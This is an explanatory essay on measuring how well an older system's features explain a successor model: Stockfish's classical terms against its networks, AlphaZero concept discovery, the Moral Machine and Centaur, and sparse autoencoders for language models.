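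If the successor predicts the conditional mean, its average score over positions with the same terms equals the average result of games from those positions. The function of the terms that best imitates the successor is then also the one that best predicts results. This may help explain why the insurance model fitted to real claims was usually more faithful to the boosted model than the surrogates fitted to the boosted model's own predictions.

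### Completeness

The usual r² against real outcomes is hard to interpret, because nobody knows in advance how much of the outcome is predictable. Completeness allows for this. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define it as

completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error).

One of their examples uses 8,906 answers from 179 Swiss students, who gave the smallest certain payment they would prefer to playing each of 50 lotteries with two possible outcomes. The naive prediction was the lottery's average payout. Expected utility theory adjusts the value of money with one fitted parameter. Cumulative prospect theory has four and also allows people to misjudge probabilities. To estimate the lowest possible error, the researchers used a table that predicted the average answer for each lottery.

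| Prediction | Squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Table of average answers | 65.58 | 100% |

Nearly all of prospect theory's seemingly large error comes from differences between people who saw the same lottery. No formula that receives only the prizes and probabilities can predict those differences, so a better formula with the same inputs would reduce the error very little. New features can reduce it more. When the researchers sorted the students into three groups by their answers to a few other lotteries, the table's error fell to 55.45, although on a different selection of students and lotteries.

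Another of their examples shows the opposite problem. People wrote sequences of eight coin flips that were meant to look random, and the task was to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. The better of two published theories was 14 percent complete. A table that used only the number of heads in the first seven flips was 59 percent complete. This number was already available to the theories, so a theorist could improve on them by using it better, without looking for new features.

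A surrogate's completeness equals its r² against the successor's output if the error is squared, the naive guess is the overall average, and the successor predicts the conditional mean. Stockfish's network does not meet these conditions exactly, because it is imperfect and its score is in pawns, not expected results. Pálsson and Björnsson's 0.497 therefore only roughly indicates how complete a weighted sum of the classical terms would be as a theory of chess results.

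Measured completeness can depend heavily on which cases are tested. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a theory about how many steps ahead people reason when they first play an unfamiliar game. The theory was 68 percent complete on games in which no choice was always worse than another, and 97 percent complete on games in which the choice it predicted had an especially large advantage against a random opponent. Stockfish's classical terms would probably also look more complete on positions where one side is a rook ahead than on even positions.

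A high figure can also reflect a model's flexibility. Fudenberg and Liang (2020) note that if a theory can approximate most patterns of behaviour, its fit to the actual data is weak evidence of its relevance. They therefore also measure its *restrictiveness*, which is low if the theory can fit arbitrary made-up behaviour well. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) suggests an inherent trade-off between restrictiveness and completeness. A chess researcher could run a similar check by fitting the same flexible function of the thirteen terms to the outputs of untrained networks. If it matched them nearly as well as it matched Stockfish's network, its fit to Stockfish's network would be no evidence that the terms are specially connected to what that network learned.

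*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) distinguishes *fitted completeness*, which scores a theory at its best-fitting parameters, from *probabilistic completeness*, which takes account of all the predictions the theory allows and how likely it makes each one. A sum of chess terms whose weights can be refitted could do well on the fitted measure and badly on the probabilistic one, because most possible weights would make a poor evaluator. For the classical evaluator with its original weights, the two measures would be equal.

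### Why playing strength cannot replace evaluation error

These bounds concern an evaluator's errors on individual positions, so they can't be applied directly to a difference in Elo ratings, which also depends on each engine's search.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared versions of Stockfish limited to search depths from 1 to 15. The versions at depths 11, 13 and 15 differed considerably in strength even though they all used the same evaluator.

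A gap in evaluation can also have little effect on playing strength. McGrath and colleagues note that Stockfish searches further during a sequence of captures, so its evaluator does not need to detect that a queen is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network needs some ability to look ahead. Testing the two evaluators on positions in the middle of exchanges would make Stockfish's look worse than it is in play. Similarly, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that the full Leela engine finds the winning moves in "forgotten puzzles" if it has enough time to search, even though its network alone ranks other moves higher.

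To apply the bounds, a researcher has to measure both evaluators' errors directly, with the search turned off, on the same positions and against the same results.

### Weights, formulas and missing features

When a weighted sum of old features fails to match a successor, the cause may be the weights, the formulas or the list of features. A network might measure passed pawns in the same way as the old system but give them more weight. It might measure a feature more accurately than the old formula did, which is one possible reason for the low weight on king safety in Stockfish's regression. Or it might respond to something the old system did not measure.

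*Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) describes an engine for xiangqi, or Chinese chess, whose old evaluator gave each piece a fixed value for each square and added up the values. The evaluator had no feature for how pieces work together, and the engine regularly fell for opening traps in which the opponent gave up four pawns for a strong attack. A version with an NNUE network won 65 percent of its games against the old one, an advantage of about 100 Elo. Changing the values in the old table could not have solved the problem, because each piece's value would still not depend on where the others stood.

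A series of fits can help to separate the three causes. The r² values in this table are invented.

| What the model may use | r² | Likely reason for the increase |
|---|---|---|
| The old terms with their original weights | 0.35 | |
| The old terms with refitted weights | 0.50 | Different weights |
| Any learnable function of the old terms | 0.60 | Weights that depend on the phase of the game or on other terms |
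| The same, plus improved formulas for the same concepts | 0.75 | More accurate measurement |

The remaining 0.25 would come from missing features or from undiscovered improvements to the old formulas. For Stockfish 14.1, only the figure for refitted weights is known.

Improved formulas are the hardest part of the series to supply. One approach is to split a term into its ingredients and weight each one separately. For king safety, these would include the number of attackers, the weakly defended squares and the safe checks. Another approach is to measure the same danger independently, for example by searching each position to see whether the attack wins material or gives mate within a few moves. If the network's score changes with this measure across positions that have the same old king-safety score, the network is probably measuring that danger more accurately than the old score does.

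Whether something is a new feature or a better formula for an old one is partly a matter of definition. In Press and Golubev's experiment, one language model proposed comparing the share of each side's legal moves that risk losing the moved piece. This could count as a new feature or as a refinement of the old mobility term, which counts safe squares. Most of the language models also proposed a material lead and the bishop pair, which the classical evaluator already scored. A proposed feature should therefore count as new only if it improves the fit of a model that already makes full use of the old features.

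Which features seem to be missing also depends on what counts as a feature of the old system. The xiangqi evaluator's inputs, the square of every piece, contained all the information about how pieces work together, but its total contained none. An analyst who treats the inputs as the old features will find that only a better function was missing, while one who treats the total as the feature will find that cooperation between pieces was missing. Both descriptions are accurate, so a claim about missing features needs to specify what was counted as the old features.

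### Whether human concepts fade with strength

Some researchers have argued that networks move away from human concepts as they get better at a task. In the 2025 conference paper *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching. They chose six concepts, including control of the centre, knight outposts and open files, and used positions that experts had labelled with them. They trained three kinds of probe to recognise each concept from the activations at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18 layers. Guessing would be right half the time.

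The best type of probe reached about 85 percent accuracy in the early layers. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 percent. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking.

This evidence compares layers of one network, all 18 of which contribute to the same move, rather than weaker and stronger systems. The comparison is still somewhat relevant to strength, because moves read from deeper layers can be much better. In Leela, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports a rise from 609 Elo after the first layer to 2,268 for the full network. But the late layers may no longer use a concept, or may store it in a form that these probes cannot read, as may have happened with AlphaZero's threats and imbalance terms. Accuracy at layer 2 could partly reflect how easy the concepts are to read from the board itself, which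 a probe on the raw input would have shown. Leela's late layers also still responded when researchers steered them with Stockfish 8's terms, so at least in that network the old terms were still connected to the choice of move.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start and so makes memorised openings useless. They collected 240 positions, 40 for each concept. According to the abstract, accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percent, but the drops in the results table range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6, with only 4 of the 18 exceeding 10 points. Accuracy fell least for control of the centre, the concept that depends least on the starting arrangement.

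The researchers take these drops as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. However, the probes were trained on standard positions, which may explain part of the drop. New probes trained on Chess960 alone were often even less accurate, but there were only 40 examples of each concept. The result is also poor evidence that concepts become harder to read as a network gets stronger, because they were less readable in Chess960, which the network plays much worse than standard chess.

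*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) comes closer to comparing systems of different strength, using two Go networks. One had learned by imitating 228,000 games and played at the level of a decent amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned through reinforcement learning, much like AlphaGo Zero, and was far stronger. The researchers took comments from about 9,500 annotated games and trained probes on both networks to predict whether the comment on a position would mention each of 30 Go terms. Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen position with the term above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

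The average score for these terms was 0.68 in the weaker network and 0.70 in the stronger one. For patterns that a program could identify directly on the board, such as walls and ladders, the averages were 0.96 and 0.98. The same terms were easy or hard to read from both networks, with a correlation of 0.97 between their scores. The terms from the comments were easiest to read from later layers, the reverse of the chess result.

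The stronger network's small advantage may not be due to its strength, because the two networks also differed in design and in the information they received about each position. For example, the score for "ko", a rule about repeated captures, was 0.80 in the weaker network and 0.86 in the stronger one, which also received part of the game's history. Still, the study found no sign that human terms become unreadable as Go networks improve.

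A term can stay readable even if the strongest players stop acting on it. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of the board game Hex, notes that while training in Go, AlphaZero began playing *joseki*, the standard corner sequences of human players, and later abandoned some of them, presumably for better moves. In the Go study, "joseki" was among the most readable terms, scoring 0.87 in both networks. Neither network was AlphaZero, so the two findings are compatible but do not test the claim directly.

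The variance formula gives a reason to expect that fading would stop at some point. As a network gets closer to the conditional mean m, the highest r² that the old features can reach approaches

Var(⟨m | c⟩) / Var(m).

This limit depends on the features and the positions, not on the network. It is above zero as long as the features carry any information about results. As a network improves, the amount that the old features explain might fall towards the limit if the network first learned from classical scores, or rise towards it if the network learned from its own games. If m is the average result between strong engines, the limit can also shift, because stronger engines hold or win positions that weaker ones would not.

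### The missing test across versions

No published study appears to fit one fixed set of old features to successive versions of an engine. The closest is McGrath and colleagues' series of fits over AlphaZero's training, but it tracks the feature weights rather than the overall fit, so it does not show whether the features explained more or less of AlphaZero as training went on.

Stockfish would make such a test fairly easy. A researcher could compute the thirteen terms from one classical version for 100,000 positions, then score the same positions with a series of networks, from the one that the developers merged in August 2020 to the one in Stockfish 19, with the search turned off. Because the scale of the scores has changed over time, the researcher would convert every score to an expected result. They would then predict each network's converted scores from the terms in three ways, using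 the original weights, refitted weights and a flexible function, and test the predictions on positions set aside. The researcher could also have strong engines play out each position and use the results to measure each network's error, which is a better guide here than its Elo rating.

If the fit of the flexible function fell as the networks became more accurate, the old features would explain the newer networks less well. If only the fit with the original weights fell, the newer networks would be using much the same information in different proportions. A drop around mid-2021 would be ambiguous, because the switch to Leela's training data could also have caused it.

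Leela's own networks could help separate the effects of strength and training data, since none of them started from a classical evaluator. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* used eight versions from a single generation of Leela to predict human moves, chosen for their wide range of strength. Fitting the same thirteen terms to those eight networks would show whether the explained share changes with strength when the training method stays the same.

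## Learning from what the old features leave unexplained

The positions where a fit is worst are a good place to look for what the successor has learned that the old features miss. A residual of two pawns could come from a kind of attack that no classical term measures, but it could also have a more ordinary cause, which researchers have to rule out before claiming to have found a new concept.

### Noise, misfit and real differences

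Some residuals are noise. Two games between the same players from the same position can end differently, and a person may answer the same question differently on two days. A network's score with the search turned off has no such noise, because the same position always gets the same score, but it may still contain accidents of training. A second network trained the same way from different random starting weights would probably not repeat those accidents, so a residual that appears in both is more likely to reflect something they learned about chess.

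Other residuals come from the form of the regression. Suppose a unit of mobility adds 1.2 pawns to a network's evaluation in the middlegame and 0.4 in the endgame, and a regression with one weight for the whole game fits a weight of 0.8. A side with one extra unit of mobility then has a residual of +0.4 in middlegames and −0.4 in endgames. Someone who looked only at middlegames might think the network had learned a new advantage of active pieces, although it uses the old mobility score throughout. Letting the weight vary with the number of pieces on the board would remove these residuals.

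If a residual remains after both checks, the two systems probably differ. To find out how, a researcher can write the suspected feature as a rule, compute it for new positions, and see whether it predicts the residuals there. The positions must be new because anyone who studies twenty unusual positions for long enough will find something they share.

### Queens about to be captured

McGrath and colleagues examined the largest errors of a probe that predicted Stockfish 8's total score from the tenth block of the fully trained AlphaZero network. These errors, or residuals, are the part of Stockfish 8's score that the probe could not recover from AlphaZero. The researchers selected the errors above the 99.95th percentile, which came from about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of these positions, the probe's score was better for White than Stockfish 8's, and in all 12 White could take Black's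 queen as part of an exchange.

When Black's queen has just captured White's and White is about to recapture, Stockfish 8's evaluation function counts the pieces on the board and puts White a queen behind. The probe predicted a much better score for White, which suggests that AlphaZero's activations already reflected the recapture. McGrath and colleagues attribute the difference to how the engines search, since Stockfish plays out exchanges before it evaluates a position and AlphaZero may not.

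Noise cannot explain these errors, because both numbers are fixed for a given position. Misfit might explain them, because the penalty on the probe's weights pulls extreme predictions towards the average. Positions in the middle of a queen exchange have some of the most extreme scores in human games, since a player who has lost a queen for nothing usually resigns. One test would be to look at positions where White is a queen down and cannot recapture. If the probe matched Stockfish 8 there, the pull towards the average could not be the cause. Another test would be to let Stockfish 8 finish the exchange before scoring, which should remove most of the error if the hypothesis is right.

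### Positions where two evaluators favour opposite sides

In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson searched their 100,000 positions for those where Stockfish 14.1's classical evaluator gave a clear advantage to one side and its network gave a clear advantage to the other. The sample position from June 2021, at −1.00 and +1.54, is a disagreement of this kind. Comparing the two scores directly, without a fitted model, avoids misfit, and requiring opposite signs rules out disagreements caused by a difference in scale.

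They then went through the positions by hand and found that the network was better at judging threats that might take several moves to carry out, such as forks (attacks on two pieces at once), mating attacks and pawns that could promote. The classical evaluator needed a search to detect these. It also tended to overrate rook and queen attacks on the king, which supports the idea that the low weight on king safety reflects a poor formula.

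This inspection was qualitative and did not count how often each pattern occurred or how often the network was right. The method also favours sharp positions, because a quiet difference in judgment rarely moves a score from a clear advantage for White to a clear advantage for Black. The network may well have learned subtler things that this filter could not catch. A fuller study could sample disagreements of every size, settle each one with a deep search, and compare how often forks and mating attacks appear in them with how often they appear in positions where the evaluators agree.

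The result is also relevant to explaining AlphaZero's queen captures. According to Pálsson and Björnsson, the 2021 version of the AlphaZero paper attributed similar tactical abilities to the network's learning to choose moves as well as evaluate positions. Stockfish's network detects tactics even though it learns only to evaluate. It also doesn't need to detect them the way AlphaZero's network might, because Stockfish's search would find most of these threats. The training targets may be a simpler explanation for both engines. Game results and search scores both depend on what happens next, so a network has to anticipate some of it to predict them well.

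### Comparing a theory with a flexible model

Noise is a much bigger problem when the target is human behaviour. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, propose a way around it. Let m be the average response in a given situation, g the prediction of a readable theory, and y the observed response, which equals m plus noise with variance σ². Then

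⟨(y − g)²⟩ = ⟨(m − g)²⟩ + σ².

Only the first term on the right can help improve the theory. Researchers also tend to examine the largest residuals, where noise is overrepresented. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the largest noise value is typically about 3.4 standard deviations among a thousand cases and about 5 among a million.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a flexible model f, such as a neural network, on the same data and compare the theory with f instead of with the data:

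⟨(f − g)²⟩ = ⟨(m − g)²⟩ + 2⟨(m − g)(f − m)⟩ + ⟨(f − m)²⟩.

These "smoothed" residuals are a better guide if the last two terms add up to less than σ². Suppose the theory is off by 0.2, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, and the network is off by 0.05, with an error unrelated to the theory's. The true squared error is 0.04. The average squared residual is 0.0625 against the data and 0.0425 against the network. Nobody can check the condition directly, because m is unknown, so the researchers relied on the smoothed residuals once the network predicted held-out data better than the theory did.

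The "regret" in *scientific regret minimization* refers to errors the theory could have avoided. A researcher looks for a pattern in the largest smoothed residuals, adds a feature that captures it, refits the theory, and repeats until the theory predicts as well as the network.

### Forty million moral decisions

Agrawal and colleagues' test case was the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a driverless car should kill if it could not avoid killing somebody. The site collected about 40 million decisions, and they used the 15 million in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

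Their readable theory gave each group a value by adding up fitted values for its members, who came in twenty types, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog. It subtracted one penalty if saving the group required the car to swerve and another if the group was crossing illegally. The probability that people save the left group is then

P(left) = exp(v_left) / (exp(v_left) + exp(v_right)),

where v is a group's value. The theory had 22 parameters. The neural network received the same facts and had more than 3,000.

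The largest disagreement between the theory and the data shows why it helps to compare the theory with the network's predictions instead. In one dilemma, a car was heading for four people and could swerve into a dog and three cats, and 99.4 percent of 649 responses were to kill the people. The theory predicted 11.5 percent and the network 16.8 percent. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3 and 25.5 percent of responses were to kill the people. A theorist who trusted the odd result would have added a preference for animals to the theory.

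Agrawal and colleagues call this noise, but it can't be ordinary sampling noise. If the true share were 16.8 percent, chance would shift the share among 649 independent responses by only about 1.5 percentage points. A recording fault or repeated answers from the same source seem more likely. The network was useful here because it drew on similar dilemmas, but that could also make it miss a real exception that affects only one dilemma.

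The largest disagreements between the theory and the network involved a person crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal crossing legally on the other side. In the most extreme case, the theory predicted that 69.9 percent of respondents would choose to kill the person, the network predicted 27.2 percent, and 30.1 percent actually did. In the theory, the penalties for crossing illegally and for being in the car's path had together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. The researchers added a rule that favours people over animals, then added further contrasts and combinations of them.

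| Model | Accuracy on new dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Values of the group members only | 71.9% |
| With penalties for swerving and illegal crossing | 75.6% |
| With six contrasts, such as people and animals, or young and old | 76.0% |
| With more contrasts | 76.4% |
| With combinations of two features | 76.4% |
| With combinations of three features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The gain of 1.2 percentage points is small, but it closes the gap with the network. Little further improvement was possible, since even a table of people's actual choices in each dilemma, scored on the data it came from, reached only 80.4 percent. Recovering the first six contrasts is a good check on the method but not a discovery about morality, because the Moral Machine's designers had deliberately built those contrasts into the dilemmas.

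The better evidence comes from new experiments on about 2,000 people, with predictions that the researchers registered in advance. In one, people who had to save either a dog or a human saved criminals 11 to 28 percent less often than other humans, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant. In another, people seemed to excuse children for crossing illegally unless an adult was with them. The researchers found three of the four differences they had predicted, and no difference in seven of the eight cases where they had predicted none. The last experiment removed the crossing signal, so nobody could tell whether a pedestrian was crossing legally, and all eight predictions for it were correct. If the car was heading for someone whom people were less inclined to save, such as a man rather than a woman, they treated that person almost like an illegal crosser.

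### Borrowing the method for chess

In chess, the successor network can serve as the flexible model. Single game results are very noisy, but the network's score estimates the average result, so the residuals from regressing that score on the old features are already smoothed in Agrawal and colleagues' sense.

But smoothing can hide an error that the two models share. If a position is worth 0.6 on average, and both the classical terms and the network predict 0.5, the smoothed residual is zero even though both are wrong. This is a real risk with the first NNUE networks for chess, which probably learned from classical scores, and a smaller one with AlphaZero. A psychologist who wants a theory of people treats the network's mistakes as a nuisance, but someone who wants to explain the network has to explain its mistakes as well.

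A flexible model also needs a lot of data, so the method is limited to large datasets unless a suitable model already exists. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built such a model, Centaur, by fine-tuning a language model on more than ten million choices from 160 psychological experiments. They used it to study how people choose between two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts of differing reliability.

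Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, produced the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating only to break ties. Binz and colleagues turned this rule into a formula and compared it with Centaur using the Akaike information criterion, which combines a model's misfit with a penalty for its number of parameters, so lower scores are better. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. In all the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. Replacing the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two considerations lowered the rule's score to 71.7.

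The new rule is readable and fits about as well as Centaur. However, the researchers appear to have scored it on the same participants in whom they found the pattern, and the criterion does not penalize choosing a rule after seeing the data. Testing the rule on new participants would show whether the improvement is real, as the new experiments did for the Moral Machine findings.

### New concepts from AlphaZero

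So far, a person has had to recognise the missing feature, which works only if they already have a name for it. McGrath and colleagues tried to avoid this limitation by splitting AlphaZero's activations into recurring patterns without using chess terms, but they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers. They concluded that their list of human concepts mainly covered the earlier layers.

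*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* goes further by looking for concepts that are absent from human games and then trying to teach them to grandmasters. Its starting points are positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, prefer different moves, because the stronger version may have learned something there that the weaker one had not. At each position, the researchers compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected. They represent a concept as a list of numbers v, one for each activation in a layer, and look for the v that

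minimises Σ|vᵢ| subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the chosen line and of a rejected line, and the dot stands for a weighted sum. The concept should therefore be more strongly present throughout the chosen line. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. As printed, the formula has a trivial solution with every vᵢ equal to zero, so the actual program presumably requires some minimum difference. Minimising the sum keeps most of the numbers at zero, as in McGrath and colleagues' sparse probes.

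*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the same work, checks the method on concepts that people already know. In one late layer, 99 percent of the inequalities for the presence of particular pieces held on new positions, compared with 76 percent for Stockfish's terms. A random v would satisfy about half. When the researchers pushed AlphaZero's activations toward known strategic themes, it solved more puzzles on those themes. This is evidence that AlphaZero uses the known themes, but it doesn't establish that it uses the new concepts.

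### Filters for teachable and novel concepts

The search produces many vectors, including some that fit only a single position. To find concepts that can be taught, Schut and colleagues collected positions that satisfied each concept's inequalities. They then looked for a student, the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of those positions. This requirement removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. They trained the student to minimise

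Σ P(a) log(P(a) / Q(a)),

summed over the training positions and the legal moves a, where P is the final version's probability for a move and Q is the student's. The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Students that trained on a concept's positions improved much more on unseen positions with the same concept than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

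The novelty filter compares human games with AlphaZero's. From 17,184 positions of each kind, Schut and colleagues calculated the main directions in which the activations vary, h₁, h₂, … for human games and a₁, a₂, … for AlphaZero's. They then measured how well the first k directions of each set can reproduce the concept:

novelty = min |v − Σβᵢhᵢ|² − min |v − Σγᵢaᵢ|²,

where each minimum is over the weights β or γ. Suppose v is (0.3, 0.9, 0.3), the main human direction is (1, 0, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1, 0). The best human approximation leaves an error of 0.9² + 0.3² = 0.90, AlphaZero's leaves 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, and the novelty is 0.72. The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried. This removed another 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 percent of the original ones passed both filters.

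The filter is weaker than the word "novel" suggests. A concept passes if directions from AlphaZero's games reproduce it better than directions from human games, even if the latter reproduce it quite well. A concept that passes is therefore more prominent in AlphaZero's games, but it may still appear in human games. The comparison also relies on AlphaZero's activations, which were shaped by training on its own games, so some of the difference may not reflect what humans know.

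### Teaching four grandmasters

In the human test, four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, each solved puzzles for three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Each grandmaster got a different set of concepts, and nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

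| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of correct answers rose from 25 to 47 percent. Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The published version reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because with these counts and a total gain of 11 puzzles it could not be below about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is suggestive but much less decisive than the published figure implies.

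The study also had no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have primed the grandmasters to look for complicated, unnatural moves, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to that. The teaching test for networks did have a control, in which students trained on random positions. A similar control for people could use the same grandmasters, with half of the final puzzles drawn from concepts the player had not studied. The gain on those puzzles would measure the effect of priming and practice.

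One of the concepts illustrates what the grandmasters had to learn. In an opening position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square in front of the king. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a knight, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then retreated to the same square. In one line, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and has the better position, but the sacrifice would lose if Black's pawn had not moved. The grandmaster who studied this concept improved from zero correct answers out of four to two.

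Provoking a weakness is an old idea, and the researchers had trouble saying what this position had in common with the concept's other examples. When they linked the concept to known ones in a graph, its strongest connections included Stockfish's space term. Such a concept is a list of numbers with some example positions. Unlike a classical term, it can't be computed by hand, and a player who has learned it may not be able to put it into words. It might help a grandmaster play better but add little to a written explanation of AlphaZero.

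### Motifs that language models write as code

Press and Golubev took the opposite approach and required every new feature to be a readable rule. These rules, called motifs, are short programs that language models wrote to separate winning positions from losing ones. The full method, BinProp, uses the motifs to explain why Stockfish 18 prefers one move to another.

To test an explanation, they started from 100 positions in master games where the best move gave an advantage of about one pawn and an alternative gave most of it away. For each position, they generated quiet positions that could follow the best move (positives) and others that could follow the alternative (negatives). To catch accidental differences between the two groups, they also made "nearby negatives", which begin like the positives but include a later mistake that loses the advantage. In one example, "Black has a pawn on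 d6" separated the positives from the negatives perfectly but was also true of the nearby negatives, so it could not be the reason for the advantage.

Press and Golubev showed the explaining model four positives and four negatives, then tested its motifs on 24 unseen positions, eight each of positives, negatives and nearby negatives. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on any of the three kinds, so a motif that classifies every positive and negative correctly but gets every nearby negative wrong scores zero.

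With all eight language models tested, BinProp scored higher than asking the same model directly for up to three motifs. It raised the average score from 3.1 to 29.6 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5 and from 6.2 to 20.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An existing method that writes commentary from probes of Leela's network scored 5.1 percent with Fable 5, although its commentary first had to be translated into code.

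Each score is the lowest of three accuracies, each measured on eight positions of one kind, so 29.6 percent does not mean that an explanation is right three times in ten. A program that answered at random for each position would be right about half the time on each kind, but its lowest accuracy would average about 35 percent, which is higher than the average score of any of the eight models, with or without BinProp. Real motifs can do worse than random because they often give the same answer for a whole group of similar positions and so score zero. The motifs do carry information about chess, since a random program would be equally common in winning and losing positions and so would not have entered BinProp's collection. Comparing the scores with those of random programs would make them easier to interpret.

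Fifteen titled players also compared pairs of explanations without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9 percent of 232 responses, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48.5 to 70.9 percent, which is compatible with no preference. On questions where the players were unanimous, they preferred BinProp's 74.6 percent of the time, but the confidence interval for that figure also included 50 percent. Two players who judged the same pair agreed only 63 percent of the time, which suggests that strong players differ a good deal in what they find explanatory.

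A motif can also be readable as code but hard to understand. Fable 5 combined several ideas in 19 of its 20 motifs. One of these motifs can be true because of a profitable capture, a weak pawn, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king. Such combinations do not seem necessary for a high score, since Anthropic's Opus 5 did almost as well, at 29.1 percent, and used a single idea in 20 of its 30 motifs.

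Press and Golubev state that their score measures how well a motif separates good positions from bad ones, not whether it reproduces the engine's reasoning. The test uses only Stockfish's evaluations of positions, so another engine with the same evaluations would produce the same motif scores, however it computed them. A motif that scores well is therefore a good general reason for preferring a move, but Stockfish's network may respond to something else that usually accompanies it.

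A small change would bring the method closer to explaining the network. Researchers could give the language model one set of positions that the network scores well above the prediction of the thirteen classical terms and another that it scores well below, instead of winning and losing positions. The language model would then search directly for what the classical terms leave out. Any motif that still predicted the difference between the network's score and the classical prediction on new positions would be a candidate for a missing feature, which researchers could test by changing the network's activations.

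## Explaining a new language model through an older one already studied

A new language model usually replaces another neural network. Researchers may already have identified and labelled many of the old network's features, and they would save a lot of work if the labels also fitted the new one. But these labelled features are a less reliable vocabulary than the thirteen terms of Stockfish's classical evaluation. Stockfish's mobility score is a formula that anyone can apply to any position, and the thirteen terms together make up the whole evaluation. A language model's features are found through a separate training procedure and capture only part of what the network does, and each label is an interpretation that may be wrong.

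### Features and labels in one network

The usual way to find such features is a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, like the one that Tiwari and colleagues used on Gemma. It approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If a is the list of activations for one word, the strength of feature i is

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·a + bᵢ),

and the approximation is

â = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

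The *decoder vector* dᵢ is the direction that feature i adds to the activations. Training sets all of these quantities except a by minimising

|a − â|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|.

The first part measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, so only a small fraction of the dictionary is active on any one word.

To label a feature, a person or another language model reads passages that strongly activate it and describes what the passages have in common. In *From Input to Output* (2026), a language-model agent tested and revised the published labels of 100 features from Google's Gemma models. The revised labels scored 9.3 percentage points higher at describing the inputs that activate each feature.

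The dictionary also depends on chance. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) builds on earlier research that found that two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn different features, many without a close counterpart in the other. A feature may therefore reflect one training run of the SAE more than it reflects the network.

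Some researchers doubt that dictionaries are necessary. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most of a network's own neurons are readable. The main evidence comes from an image network whose last layer had almost no readable neurons. After improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If the same is true of language models, researchers could label neurons directly, but they would still have to match the old network's neurons with the new one's and check the labels again.

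### Reading the new network with the old dictionary

If the new network is a further-trained copy of the old one, researchers can run the old SAE on it unchanged. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) does this with a small Gemma model trained separately on four tasks. Because the SAE stays fixed, any change in its output must come from the network. But a change in a feature's activity may not reflect a change in the concept it is labeled with. If training moves another concept's direction so that it partly overlaps with wᵢ, feature i will become active on that concept too, and its old label will be wrong.

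*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an old SAE dictionary still fit a model over five generations, each trained only on text that the previous one had written. A control series received the same amount of training on fresh real text. Compared with the control, the first SAE reconstructed the activations increasingly poorly. In Gemma 2 2B, the larger of the two models, an early layer stayed largely stable while a late layer changed substantially.

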